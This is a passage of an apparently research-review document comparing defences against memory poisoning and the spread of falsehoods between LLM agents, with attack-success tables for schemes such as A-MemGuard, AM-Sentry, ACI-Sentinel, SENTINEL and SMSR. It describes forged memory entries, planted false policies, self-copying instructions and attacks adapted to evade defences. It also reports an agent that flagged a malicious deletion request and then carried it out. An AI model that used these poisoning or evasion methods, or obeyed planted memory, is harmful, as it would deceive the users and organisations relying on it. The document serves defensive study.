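Vendors sometimes report how often a check acts, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of protection. Pan and colleagues recorded how often three of the defences rejected, rewrote or quarantined a record, separately for clean and poisoned histories.

| Type of poisoning | Sanitisation: clean / poisoned | Judge: clean / poisoned | A-MemGuard: clean / poisoned |
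|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0% / 0.85% | 0% / 5.13% | 0% / 0% |
| Evidence | 0% / 0% | 0.43% / 1.29% | 26.82% / 16.20% |
| Scope | 0.19% / 0.10% | 0.77% / 3.74% | 46.49% / 17.94% |
| Selection | 0.17% / 0.17% | 0.69% / 2.43% | 26.74% / 16.49% |
| Path | 2.31% / 2.31% | 4.07% / 13.96% | 34.05% / 28.71% |

Sanitisation intervened on under 1% of records in four of the five types, although the same kind of check had rejected every entry when Sunil and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini. A-MemGuard intervened far more often, but mostly on the wrong records. For scope poisoning, it acted on 46.49% of records in clean histories and 17.94% in poisoned ones.

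The reason is that A-MemGuard assumes most records are honest. It has a model reason to an answer from each record relevant to a question, then scores how far each line of reasoning departs from the consensus. It quarantines the outliers and gives the agent a "lesson" drawn from them. In MemForm's evidence poisoning, on average, three of the four records in a poisoned history are forged, so the honest one is the outlier. A clean scope history is less consistent than a poisoned one because it contains some cases where merging was right and others where it was wrong, and this disagreement looks like an anomaly.

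Real attackers would usually control a much smaller share of the whole memory (MemMorph's three records are 1% of the store), but they can still hold a majority of the vote. This is because A-MemGuard compares only the records that the agent retrieves for a question, and attackers write theirs to be retrieved. With content poisoning, there was only one entry and nothing to compare it with, so A-MemGuard skipped the check every time. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) argues more generally that the method does not suit memories made up of facts, because a fact such as a colleague's email address has no line of reasoning to compare.

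The path results show most clearly why intervention rates need careful interpretation. The clean and poisoned histories contain the same records in different orders. Sanitisation treated both histories alike, but the judge acted on 4.07% of records in the clean order and 13.96% in the poisoned order. The records' content cannot explain that gap. The judge received up to four records at a time with an instruction to assess each independently, but its verdicts probably depended on which records were grouped together.

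The rate at which a check acts on records also does not predict how well it stops attacks. A-MemGuard acted on more records in clean path histories than in poisoned ones, yet it worked against path poisoning, cutting attack success from 56.8% to 21.4%. Comparing records side by side probably undoes some of the effect of their order. When Pan and colleagues repeated the tests on Claude Sonnet 5, the judge cut the success rate of path poisoning from 37.1% to 19.2%, compared with a fall of only three points on DeepSeek. The judge model and the records were the same in both tests, so the judge presumably removed much the same records. But A-MemGuard raised the success rate of evidence poisoning on Claude from 19.1% to 30.7%.

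These results are for an adaptation of A-MemGuard, because the agents in MemForm lack the retrieval and planning steps that the original relies on, so they do not show how well the original works. They do show that acting on 30% of records does not necessarily mean catching 30% of attacks.

### Changing how memory forms

Changing the memory system reduced the success of path poisoning more than any check did. The agents in the main test update their policy after each record. When Pan and colleagues had them read all the records together instead, attack success fell from 53.7% to 0% on DeepSeek and from 33.5% to 1.7% on Claude. Giving newer records more weight, which many builders would consider sensible, raised attack success to 99.3% on DeepSeek and 58.0% on Claude. In a memory that keeps each record separate, changing the order of the records had no effect in any of 209 cases.

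Where storage allows, a simple remedy for selection poisoning is also to keep every record and reread them all. DeepSeek answered 96.2% of the questions correctly when given all nine records, up from 28.8% with only the misleading four. This does little against evidence poisoning, which still succeeded 50.2% of the time against the memory that never merges its records, because forged records came up in every search. Keeping and rereading every record also takes storage and model time, which Pan and colleagues did not measure.

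### Scoring the kind of entry and its sender

Torres and colleagues tested a defence that uses more specific questions. Their attacks reached an office assistant through emails or calendar invitations. A typical message mentioned in passing that a new colleague handles records and should get a copy of client proposals. They ran 16 such scenarios on five memory systems with four language models. Without a defence, 98% of the attacks reached memory and about 60% later changed what the agent did.

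They first ran the attack texts through two of the input filters that Dash and colleagues had tested. DataFilter detected none. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, detected 85% of the versions worded as orders and 6% of those worded as polite information.

Their own defence, AM-Sentry, has three policies for writing and an optional screen for reading. The most lenient policy simply asks a model whether the entry will be useful. The middle one has the model give four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness u, reliability r, type t (1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0 for a fact) and origin o (1 for the user, 0.5 for a client, 0.2 for an untrusted sender). Ordinary code then computes

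U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o),

and stores the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

This policy can admit poisoned entries such as the false signature rule. As a workflow from a business partner, the rule has V = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it passes. It would also pass as an instruction, with V = 0.5. A statement of fact has V = 0 no matter who sent it, so only the usefulness test can stop a false one. In the experiments, the policy always admitted about 70% or more of the poisoned entries with both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

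The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any entry that could harmfully change the agent's behaviour. If an entry passes, a second model call looks for signs that it manipulated the first call. This policy admitted 15% of the poisoned entries on average with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. With Llama 3.1 8B it admitted 77%, because the small model could not apply the checklist reliably.

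PromptArmor's 6% and the strict policy's 85% are both for the politely worded attacks, but the two checks differ in where they run and what they look for. PromptArmor screens input for prompt injection, while the checklist is applied at memory and covers who sent the text and what would happen if the agent believed it. Nobody has applied the checklist to input, which would separate the effects of these two differences.

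The screen on reading compares each retrieved entry with the current request. It drops entries that are irrelevant, contain instructions without a trusted source, contain unverifiable outside claims, or contradict trusted information. With the strict policy and the screen together, under 12% of attacks succeeded on average with the three larger models and 20% with Llama. The screen helped most with the weaker policies, and it largely made up for Llama's failures with the checklist.

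This is the best result for any memory check in these studies, but it comes from the least demanding test. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, and none of their attackers knew about the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues' optimised instruction also looked nearly perfect on all six models until the attacker adapted.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Torres and colleagues measured usefulness on a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, asking each agent to recall facts and carry out tasks. On A-Mem, the strict policy or the screen reduced the overlap between the agent's answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and hardly changed the agent's choice of tools. The loss was larger with Llama because it rejected harmless entries indiscriminately. ExpeL, a system that stores past action plans, also lost more as the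 policies grew stricter, as one would expect from a check that treats anything resembling an instruction as suspect.

The loss of only 0.04 was measured on 32 events, a small sample of what an assistant reads in a year. Torres and colleagues also give no false positive rate for entries, and the legitimate entries most likely to be wrongly flagged are those that resemble attacks. For example, a supplier's real notice of new bank details looks much like a fraudulent one, and an agent that doesn't keep it in memory will pay the wrong account.

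MemForm allows a more direct comparison of benefit and harm. On Claude Sonnet 5, A-MemGuard lowered the average attack success rate by 1.8 percentage points, but with clean memories it turned 5.2% of correct answers wrong. If each such error did as much harm as a successful attack, and a share *a* of questions drew on poisoned memory, the check would do more good than harm only if 1.8*a* > 5.2(1 − *a*), or *a* above 74%. On DeepSeek, it lowered attack success by 8.2 points and turned 2.4% of correct answers wrong, so the threshold is 23%.

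A successful attack usually does more harm than a wrong answer. If it did a hundred times as much, A-MemGuard's benefits would equal its drawbacks on Claude when about 3% of questions drew on poisoned memory, and on DeepSeek at about 0.3%. The share may be below 0.3% for an assistant that mostly summarises internal documents. It may be at least that high for one that pays invoices from a public inbox, where a single bad payment could also do far more harm than a hundred wrong answers.

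## Experiments on failures that spread between agents

A memory check on the finance agent does not protect the agent that keeps the supplier records, because that agent learned the signature rule from a weekly report. Agents that work together have to read each other's messages, so a company cannot block those messages without ending the collaboration.

### Three different cascades

Researchers use "cascade" for three things. The first is an honest error that spreads, as when the finance agent misreads a £500 limit as £5,000 and the supplier-records agent builds on the mistake. The second is a planted falsehood that becomes consensus, as when an outsider plants the false limit and the agents repeat it to each other until all of them treat it as fact. The third is a self-copying instruction, which includes a command to each agent that reads it to pass it on. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov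 and colleagues, 2026) defines a cascade attack as a self-reinforcing spread of "adversarial or erroneous influence", which is broad enough to cover all three.

A self-copying instruction has to contain a command, so it carries a strong signal, whereas a planted falsehood may carry only a weak one.

*Prompt Infection* (2024) was an early demonstration of self-copying instructions. In its experiments, neither tagging messages nor the usual defences against prompt injection were enough alone. For errors not caused by an attacker, Xie and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,600 records of agents working together. It sorted the failures into 14 types, including failures to verify the result. Such records show how groups of agents go wrong, but not how many errors a defence would have stopped.

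The experimental evidence on spread between agents is more limited than the evidence on memory poisoning, where at least nine studies have tested defences, several of them on current models. Defences tested against spread include a detector by Venkatesh and colleagues that monitors how agents influence one another. Three studies tested checks on the messages themselves, but two used models from 2024, one is a workshop paper with figures that do not add up, and only one included an attack adapted to a defence.

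### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building groups of agents, using three or four agents per group. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, workers communicate through a manager, and in a mesh, all agents read one shared conversation.

To imitate an honest error, the researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. After each message, they recorded which agents had adopted the notice, meaning that their output repeated or relied on it. Mentioning the notice only to reject it did not count. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted it by the end, even though some groups included a reviewer. This probably overstates how easily honest errors spread, because models learn to follow their standing instructions and a misread figure has no such authority.

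In a separate test of planted falsehoods, the attacker could insert only one message, and the attack succeeded if the group's final result contained the falsehood. The tasks were data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, kind of task and wording. A plain false statement reached the final result in at most about 12% of runs, except in MetaGPT's mathematics tasks (47%). Attacks succeeded far more often when the same statement was presented as company policy or as a security warning. The last two columns below are averages over the three kinds of task.

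| Framework | Shape | Agents that adopted the outdated notice | Final result false, policy wording | Final result false, security wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89% | 92% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 43% | 41% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Xie and colleagues based their spread threshold on transmission rates from a different test, in which agents passed on a meaningless codeword. When they refitted the model to the real attacks, the chance β of passing on the falsehood ranged from 0.22 to 0.985 and the chance δ of dropping it never exceeded 0.02, though the curves matched the data less closely. The threshold is also unreliable for one-way chains. Their spectral radius is zero, so it predicts no growth, but falsehoods reached the end of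 the LangChain and MetaGPT chains in most runs.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. They counted how many rounds of output contained the error before somebody intervened. The count rose from 1.0 for an intervention at step 2 to 3.9 for one at step 6, but it would rise with any delay, so it does not show that late corrections fail more often.

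### Network shape, roles and models

An error's starting point can matter more than the shape of the network. In the two star frameworks, a notice that started with the manager reached every agent. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. If these are average shares of the four agents, the worker that first received the notice must often have ignored it, because one infected agent in four would already make the rate 25%. The manager may therefore have done less to limit the spread than it appears.

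A central coordinator can also make a group harder to attack from outside. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran 300 attacks on groups of four agents, using ten models and several ways of organising the work. When the attacker planted an instruction in a tool's result, AutoGen groups carried it out 27% of the time with a central coordinator, 56% when the agents took turns in a fixed order, and 52% when each agent chose who went next. In CrewAI, overall safety scores were nearly the same with a coordinator (37%) as without one (36%). The researchers warn that the coordinator is also a single point of failure, which fits the result for notices that start with the manager.

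Agents' roles can affect an attack's success more than the network's shape does. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one attack on the same network shapes with different role descriptions. The attack could work almost every time with one set of roles and almost never with another. In the paper's main tests, groups with a critic, an agent that reviews the others' work, were generally more resistant.

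However, the evidence that critics help is weaker than it looks. CAMEL, which has a critic and had the lowest attack success rates overall, solved only 14% of coding tasks without an attack, compared with 51% to 58% for the other systems. An and colleagues suggest that it often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason it failed at its ordinary work. The reviewers in Xie and colleagues' groups also did not reliably stop the outdated notice.

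An agent can recognise that a request may be harmful and still carry it out. In one of Kavathekar and colleagues' tests, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them. A more capable model may not help. An and colleagues found the lowest attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini, not the larger GPT-4o.

An et al. and Kavathekar et al. ran each group of agents on one model at a time, so their benchmarks don't show whether a group of different models would limit the spread of errors better. There is good reason to expect that it would, because agents running the same model share blind spots, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

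### Filters on messages between agents

Most benchmarks of long or complicated attacks do not test a filter at the handoff between agents. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present *AgentLAB*, a benchmark with 644 test cases for attacks that unfold over many turns, including memory poisoning. They report that defences designed for a single turn do not reliably stop these attacks. None of the benchmark's five attack types involves a compromise that spreads from one agent to another.

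An and colleagues come closer, with 1,356 cases in which one malicious agent tries to affect the group's final answer. Hijacking makes the group do something the user did not ask for, disruption stops it from completing the task, and exfiltration makes it reveal confidential information. They tested several defences on coding tasks, including three that work on text:

- an existing classifier for prompt injection;
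- repeating the user's task to the agents, to keep them focused on it;
- ACI-Sentinel, their own defence, which copies out the parts of an agent's answer that help with the user's question and drops the rest before the next step.

| System | Attacker's aim | ASR, no defence | ASR, classifier | ASR, task repeated | ASR, ACI-Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Hijacking | 92.8% | 96.4% | 79.7% | 8.1% |
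| AutoGen | Disruption | 96.4% | 99.8% | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| AutoGen | Exfiltration | 54.0% | 36.7% | 60.0% | 0.2% |
| AgentVerse | Hijacking | 50.3% | 53.1% | 32.5% | 11.7% |
| AgentVerse | Disruption | 60.4% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 73.8% |
| AgentVerse | Exfiltration | 61.6% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| MetaGPT | Hijacking | 79.4% | 91.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| MetaGPT | Disruption | 79.6% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
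| MetaGPT | Exfiltration | 60.4% | 60.7% | 71.6% | 9.8% |

With the classifier switched on, the attack success rate went up in six of the nine tests and fell clearly in only one. The classifier also cut MetaGPT's success on ordinary coding tasks from 58% to 26%. An and colleagues say it detects these attacks poorly because a malicious agent relies on the trust that other agents place in it, so its messages need none of the patterns that a prompt-injection classifier looks for.

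ACI-Sentinel did much better against hijacking and exfiltration because it only has to recognise text that is irrelevant to the task, rather than recognise an attack. It failed against disruption in two of the three systems, probably because a misleading statement about the task looks relevant. The false signature rule would pass for the same reason, since a rule about signatures is relevant to a report on invoices.

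An and colleagues then optimised the hijacking attacks to evade ACI-Sentinel. The success rate rose from 7% to 37% on AutoGen, from 3% to 13% on AgentVerse and from 0% to 10% on MetaGPT. ACI-Sentinel remained useful, but tests using attacks not designed to evade it had overstated its protection.

### Tracing each claim

A check can stop a relevant falsehood only by comparing it with something else. Xie and colleagues built a plug-in that reads each message before the next agent receives it. If the finance agent reports that Harrow Paper sent an invoice for £4,800 and that such invoices need one signature, the plug-in first uses GPT-4o-mini to split the report into separate claims.

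A small language model then compares each claim with a record of claims the plug-in has already confirmed. The record, called a lineage graph, also stores where each claim came from and which claims support or contradict it. If the confirmed claims imply the new one, the plug-in passes it on. If they contradict it, the plug-in sends the message back to be rewritten, along with the conflicting evidence. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the contradicted claim so the group can continue.

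The plug-in's mode determines how it handles claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. In Speed mode, it forwards them labeled as uncertain and keeps them out of the confirmed record. Balanced mode checks them if they come from an influential agent, such as one that combines the others' work, and Strict mode checks them all. These checks use GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base.

Xie and colleagues tested the plug-in on one framework of each shape (MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph). They compared it with agents that review their own messages, a guardrail called AGrail that replaces whole messages it considers unsafe, and a control-flow guard that restricts which agent may act next. A result counts as clean if it does not contain the falsehood, even if it is useless. The columns for disguised attacks show averages that exclude the plain false statement, because that attack mostly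 fails even without a defence.

| Defence | Clean results, all attacks | Clean results, disguised attacks | Clean and usable, disguised attacks | Seconds per clean, usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 6% | 6% | 92 |
| Plug-in, Speed | 89% | 86% | 84% | 150 |
| Plug-in, Balanced | 93% | 90% | 89% | 180 |
| Plug-in, Strict | 94% | 93% | 91% | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 69% | 1% | 99 |
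| Control-flow guard | 76% | 68% | 2% | 65 |

Without any defence, the disguised attacks succeeded in about 98% of runs on these frameworks. In Speed mode, the plug-in stopped about 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, rising to 93% in Strict mode. Xie and colleagues give a headline figure of infection prevented in at least 89% of runs, which is an average over frameworks and wordings. The weakest result was 58%, for LangGraph in Speed mode against the policy wording.

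AGrail and the control-flow guard kept most results clean largely by preventing the group of agents from finishing. An and colleagues saw the same problem on MetaGPT, where AGrail reduced hijacking from 79% to 12% but also reduced success on ordinary coding tasks from 58% to 7%.

The plug-in made the work take roughly 3.6 to 5.3 times as long, based on an undefended run that took 41 seconds in a separate comparison. That delay may be acceptable for a weekly report but not for an agent answering a customer.

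The plug-in barely helped when Xie and colleagues let it judge claims but not block them. In that test, 3% of results were clean, compared with 2% with no defence. The share was 14% when they removed the screening and verification, and 40% when the plug-in judged whole messages instead of separate claims, though results in that last test varied widely between runs.

On a small set of claims labelled by people, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 20.5% of the unsupported ones, while the plug-in's much smaller model, built for comparing claims, accepted 2.3%. A small specialised model can therefore be safer than a general language model for this task.

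The knowledge base makes these results harder to apply elsewhere. Xie and colleagues built it themselves, while the competing defences had only the task and its data source. To catch the false signature rule, a company would have to give the plug-in its real payment policy and keep that policy up to date. Otherwise, the rule would stay uncertain, and the supplier-records agent would receive it with a warning label, which the agent might ignore.

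The plug-in also slows the spread without ending it, by the researchers' own threshold. In LangGraph, Speed mode cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents that had adopted the falsehood by the end from 80% to 18%. But βρ(A) was still larger than δ, so the falsehood could reach more agents in a longer run. βρ(A) also remained larger than δ with Speed mode in AutoGen and with Strict mode in both frameworks.

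Xie and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt to the defence, tampering with tools, and long-term poisoning of an agent's profile. Every defence test also included an attack, so there is no false positive rate. The nearest substitute is the set of runs with a plain false statement, where Speed mode produced a clean and usable result 95% of the time.

### Four controls at the boundaries between agents

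In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) report that four controls together reduced the success rate of injection attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. They tested a group of six agents that work together to analyse financial documents, using 14 types of attack with 50 attempts each. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. They ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates, so the figures do not describe any single model.

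Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to each message. Sanitisation checks the format and length of everything entering or leaving an agent and uses a classifier to look for instructions. Scoped access gives each agent only the tools its role requires, and anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns of communication. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for each attack route.

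| Control | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

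Paul and Nandy credit sanitisation with a 78% reduction, which is the fall in success rate from 43% to 9.5% for attacks through tool results. Sanitisation made no difference to attacks through messages between agents. This is odd, because one of those attacks floods the receiving agent with long messages, and the sanitiser limits length. Paul and Nandy also say that anomaly detection "caught" 84% of cascading attempts. That figure matches the fall from 28% to 4.5%, so it is a share of the attacks that would have succeeded, not of all attempts.

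The numbers have other problems. The rates with all four controls average 3.2%, not 4.2%, when weighted by the number of attack types. With 50 attempts per type, an average over four types should be a multiple of 0.5%, but 2.8%, 4.6% and 1.2% are not. The controls may still complement each other, as the study claims, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

The result for message signing needs particular caution because a signature shows only who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. If the finance agent follows the false rule, it will still sign its weekly report. Paul and Nandy include attacks in which a compromised agent puts harmful instructions in its own output, and signing alone should not stop those. A fall from 31% to 2.8% is plausible only if most of the test messages lacked a valid signature.

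In the test, scoped tool access stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but Paul and Nandy do not say how many attempts there were. It reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results only from 43% to 34%, presumably because many of these attacks misused tools within the agent's role.

The controls add little delay, about 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second task with 15 messages. The sanitiser's classifier has a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate is per message and the errors are independent, about 29% of 15-message tasks would have at least one harmless message flagged.

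The researchers revised their attacks to get past the agents' standing instructions, but they did not revise them to get past the four controls, so it is unknown how well the controls would work against an attacker who knew about them. Paul and Nandy's slides list a success rate above 85% for adaptive attackers alongside the results, but that figure comes from a review of other studies.

All these defences also need someone who can put a check between the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes between groups of agents run by one organisation, groups run by several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. If Harrow Paper used its own agents to send invoices, its customer could check incoming messages but could not install the claim-tracing plug-in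 among those agents or limit their tools.

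## Experiments with permissions, provenance and isolation

A company can limit the effect of the false signature rule within its own systems even after the agent has stored it. A *permission*, such as a two-signature requirement in the payment tool, limits which tools, recipients and data the agent may use. *Provenance* records the source of stored text so that text from untrusted sources can carry less authority. A rule labelled "from a Harrow Paper document" would then not count as company policy. *Isolation* keeps memories, sessions or agents apart. If the finance agent kept a separate memory for each supplier, it would not load the rule when paying a different supplier.

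### What popular frameworks provide

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited three frameworks for building agents, LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK. It checked each for six controls: a gate between planning and acting, limited tool permissions, checks on memory writes, checks at each step inside the agent, authenticated messages between agents, and monitoring. Of the 18 combinations of framework and control, none was on by default, ten were at least partly available if the builder configured them, and eight were missing. No framework checked memory writes, though the OpenAI SDK had no memory of its own to check. The audit did not measure how well the controls worked.

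The choice of framework gives little protection by itself. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) reports that poisoned text from earlier in a session led agents to repeat a false claim in 67% to 93% of responses. OpenClaw had the lowest rate, but it also had the lowest accuracy without an attack.

Hossain and colleagues then built a simulated LangChain agent that decides claims for welfare benefits. The agent was supposed to approve households of more than two people with an income under $40,000. At the 11th of 40 claims, the researchers added a false policy note to its memory, with an instruction to deny applicants from Region B who earned under $30,000. With Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, the wrongful denial rate for the targeted applicants rose to 88.9%, averaged over three runs, and accuracy over all claims fell from 90.8% to 55.8%. Claude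 Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o got every targeted claim wrong after the note was added, but their overall accuracy fell only to 87.5% because they handled the other applicants better.

A memory validator rejected the note in every run, and no targeted decision changed. Qwen's accuracy with the validator was 96.7%, higher than before the attack, so this model's results vary by several points for other reasons. The validator uses a few fixed rules to reject outside text that contains wording for overriding a policy or that is not in JSON, a structured data format. It also rejects any entry, whatever its source, that matches a pattern for denying a group of people.

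Hossain and colleagues wrote both the patterns and the note, so the result does not show how many differently worded notes the validator would catch. The validator would keep Harrow Paper's false rule out of memory, but it would also keep out the rest of the guide, because suppliers do not write guides in JSON. If the agent first summarised the guide and the system recorded the summary as the agent's own text, only the patterns about groups of people would apply, and the false rule would pass. Hossain and colleagues also prove that a validator and a gate on actions together prevent one poisoned write from causing a lasting violation. The proof assumes that the validator rejects every harmful write, which is difficult to achieve.

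### Permissions, and harm within them

The second control in the same study is a policy gate, which allows only listed tools and file locations. Without it, all 100 attempts to misuse the agent's tools succeeded, whether by reading files outside the agent's folder, calling outside services or changing protected files. With the gate on, none succeeded, and each check took about 0.1 milliseconds. But the gate would not have helped the applicants from Region B, because the agent has permission to deny claims.

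*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests an agent whose memory still returns a policy that the company has withdrawn. A guardrail on the agent's tools blocked a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) in only 9 of 360 runs. The agent never got around a block. Blocks were rare because the old policy led the agent to actions that the guardrail's rule did not class as dangerous. The study concludes that the control has to act when the agent reads its memory.

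More detailed permissions narrow the gap. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets builders write rules about the contents of a tool call, and ordinary code enforces them. A rule might allow payments only to accounts on the supplier list. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the first version of Progent cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. The paper also tests Progent on *AgentPoison*, which starts with harmful entries already in memory. The rules restrict what the agent does with a poisoned entry but don't remove it. The supplier-list rule would allow a payment of £4,800 to Harrow Paper's usual account.

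An attack success rate combines the effect of permissions with the model's own refusals. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates the two by recording everything that passes between an agent and its model. The attacks came from another agent over A2A, a standard for messages between agents, and tried to make the target install a program that steals files. Han ran them 900 times on three agents, each with five models. The model refused in 50% of runs, and in 14% it began to comply, then stopped on its own. A control outside the model, such as a list of permitted commands, stopped 9%, and the remaining 27% succeeded.

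The controls outside the model stopped 82 of the 325 attacks that reached them, or 25%. They seem to contribute little to the overall figures because the model had already refused or stopped in most runs. A company that moved to a model that refuses less often would depend much more on these controls.

### Labels that an attacker can write

A provenance label is useful only if attackers cannot forge it. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies forged entries that look like an agent's notes on its own past work. The entries describe a required safety check as already done, so the agent skips it. The attacker can write directly to memory, for example through a compromised plug-in.

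The SENTINEL defence has five layers. The first is a keyword filter. The next two give each entry a trust score based on its recorded source and reject entries with a low score. The fourth searches for further suspicious phrases. The last, called the Reasoning Guard, scores how closely an entry resembles a forged record, for instance by checking whether it cites more earlier runs than the memory contains.

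Without SENTINEL, an agent that imports health records skipped the required validation in all 50 trials. With SENTINEL, it skipped validation in none (95% interval 0% to 7%). Removing any one of the first four layers made no difference, but removing the fifth, the Reasoning Guard, brought the attack success rate back to 100%. The guard alone reduced it to 0%. Multiplying the layers' miss rates would not have revealed that the other four did nothing against this attack. The provenance layers failed because they relied on the source field stored with each entry, which the attacker had filled in with the agent's own name.

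The Reasoning Guard raised no false alarms on 326 harmless records, which puts the upper limit for its false positive rate at about 1.2%. But Karamchandani and colleagues drew up its list of suspicious phrases by studying their own attack, and in a preliminary test it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns.

### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signatures can stop attackers from faking a memory's source. In *SMSR*, Tarun Sharma argues that some such record of the source is necessary, citing a theorem about fixed filters that decide whether an agent can read a memory based only on its content and the user's question. Sharma claims that for any such filter, an attacker with unlimited time can always write a false entry that passes.

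In the proof, agents search memory by turning each text into a numerical embedding and retrieving the entries closest to the question. Sharma assumes that for any question, some fluent text has an embedding as close to the question's as the attacker needs. The attacker adds one false sentence to a long text of this kind. The sentence hardly changes the embedding, so the entry still seems relevant and well written.

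This argument does not prove the full theorem. A fixed filter that rejects every entry lets no false ones through. The proof also does not address a filter that stores the company's real policy and compares each entry with it. It does support the narrower conclusion that a filter cannot detect a false rule from its relevance and fluent wording.

SMSR's first component adds a tag to every entry that comes through the normal route:

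tag = HMAC_K(content, session, time),

where HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code from a text and K is a secret key on the company's server. The agent may read only entries with a valid tag. Changing one character of an entry invalidates its tag, and the chance of guessing a valid one is at most 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Sharma tested this using Claude Haiku 4.5, with 15 questions about an invented company's policies and ten legitimate entries in the store. The table gives the share of answers that contained the attacker's false policy. The heuristic filter looks for keywords, unusual text and outlying meanings.

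| Poisoned entries | No defence | Heuristic filter | Signatures | Signatures and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned, one or three | 93–100% | 87–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Validly signed, one | 93% | – | 100% | 37.8% |
| Validly signed, three | 93% | – | 93% | 92.7% |

The 0% for unsigned entries follows from the design, since the agent never receives them. This protects a company whose misconfigured database is open to outsiders. It doesn't stop Harrow Paper's rule, because the finance agent saved it through the normal route and the server would sign it. As with signed messages between agents, the signature proves who wrote the entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true.

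For validly signed poison, the second component uses a vote. The system retrieves a pool of m relevant entries and draws five random samples of k = 5 entries each. The model answers the question once from each sample, and the most common verdict wins. If t entries in the pool are false, a sample contains none of them with probability

C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. With one false entry in a pool of 11, this is 6/11, so each sample contains the false entry 45% of the time. The attacker wins only if at least three of the five samples contain it, which happens at most 41.5% of the time. The measured rate was 37.8%.

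The result depends heavily on pool size. With 20 legitimate entries in the store, the limit fell to 10.4% and the measured rate to 8.0%. With three false entries in the small store, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. Keeping the limit at 10% against three false entries requires a pool of 57 relevant entries, and few companies will have that many on a subject as narrow as signatures on Harrow Paper's invoices.

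The vote also has to count answers by meaning, because true answers vary in wording while the false one tends to repeat. In one run, counting identical sentences let the false answer win in 14 of 15 cases. Having a judge label the same answers as correct or malicious, and counting those labels, reduced this to two. Such a judge has to know the company's rules, but grouping the answers by meaning would not require that knowledge.

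Sharma also tested an attacker who used only ordinary conversation, so the agent wrote and signed the poisoned memories itself. Signatures and voting together reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3% in 150 trials, with all of the improvement coming from voting.

A version of A-MemGuard did better on the larger store, with 3.8% of attacks succeeding against SMSR's 8.0%. Sharma calls the two comparable because their intervals overlap. But with 450 trials each, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the trials were independent. This version of A-MemGuard discards an answer based on memory when it differs from the model's answer without memory. A model that has never seen a company's policies will also give answers that differ from true entries, so the method probably discards many correct answers too.

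Voting takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. Signatures did not affect accuracy. But Sharma recommends changing the signing key every 30 to 90 days, and each change invalidates all the older memories. A company that wanted to keep them would have to sign them again, including any poisoned ones.

### Labels that are correct and still fail

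Even an accurate label works only if it changes what the agent does. Han's three agents differed in how they labelled messages from other agents. HERMES warned its model that the sender was untrusted, OpenClaw noted only that the message had arrived over A2A, and Claude Code, which has no built-in A2A support, added no label.

| Agent | Label on the message | Model refused | Stopped later | Attack succeeded |
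|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES | Warning that the sender is untrusted | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| OpenClaw | Note that it came over A2A | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| Claude Code | None | 46% | 9% | 45% |

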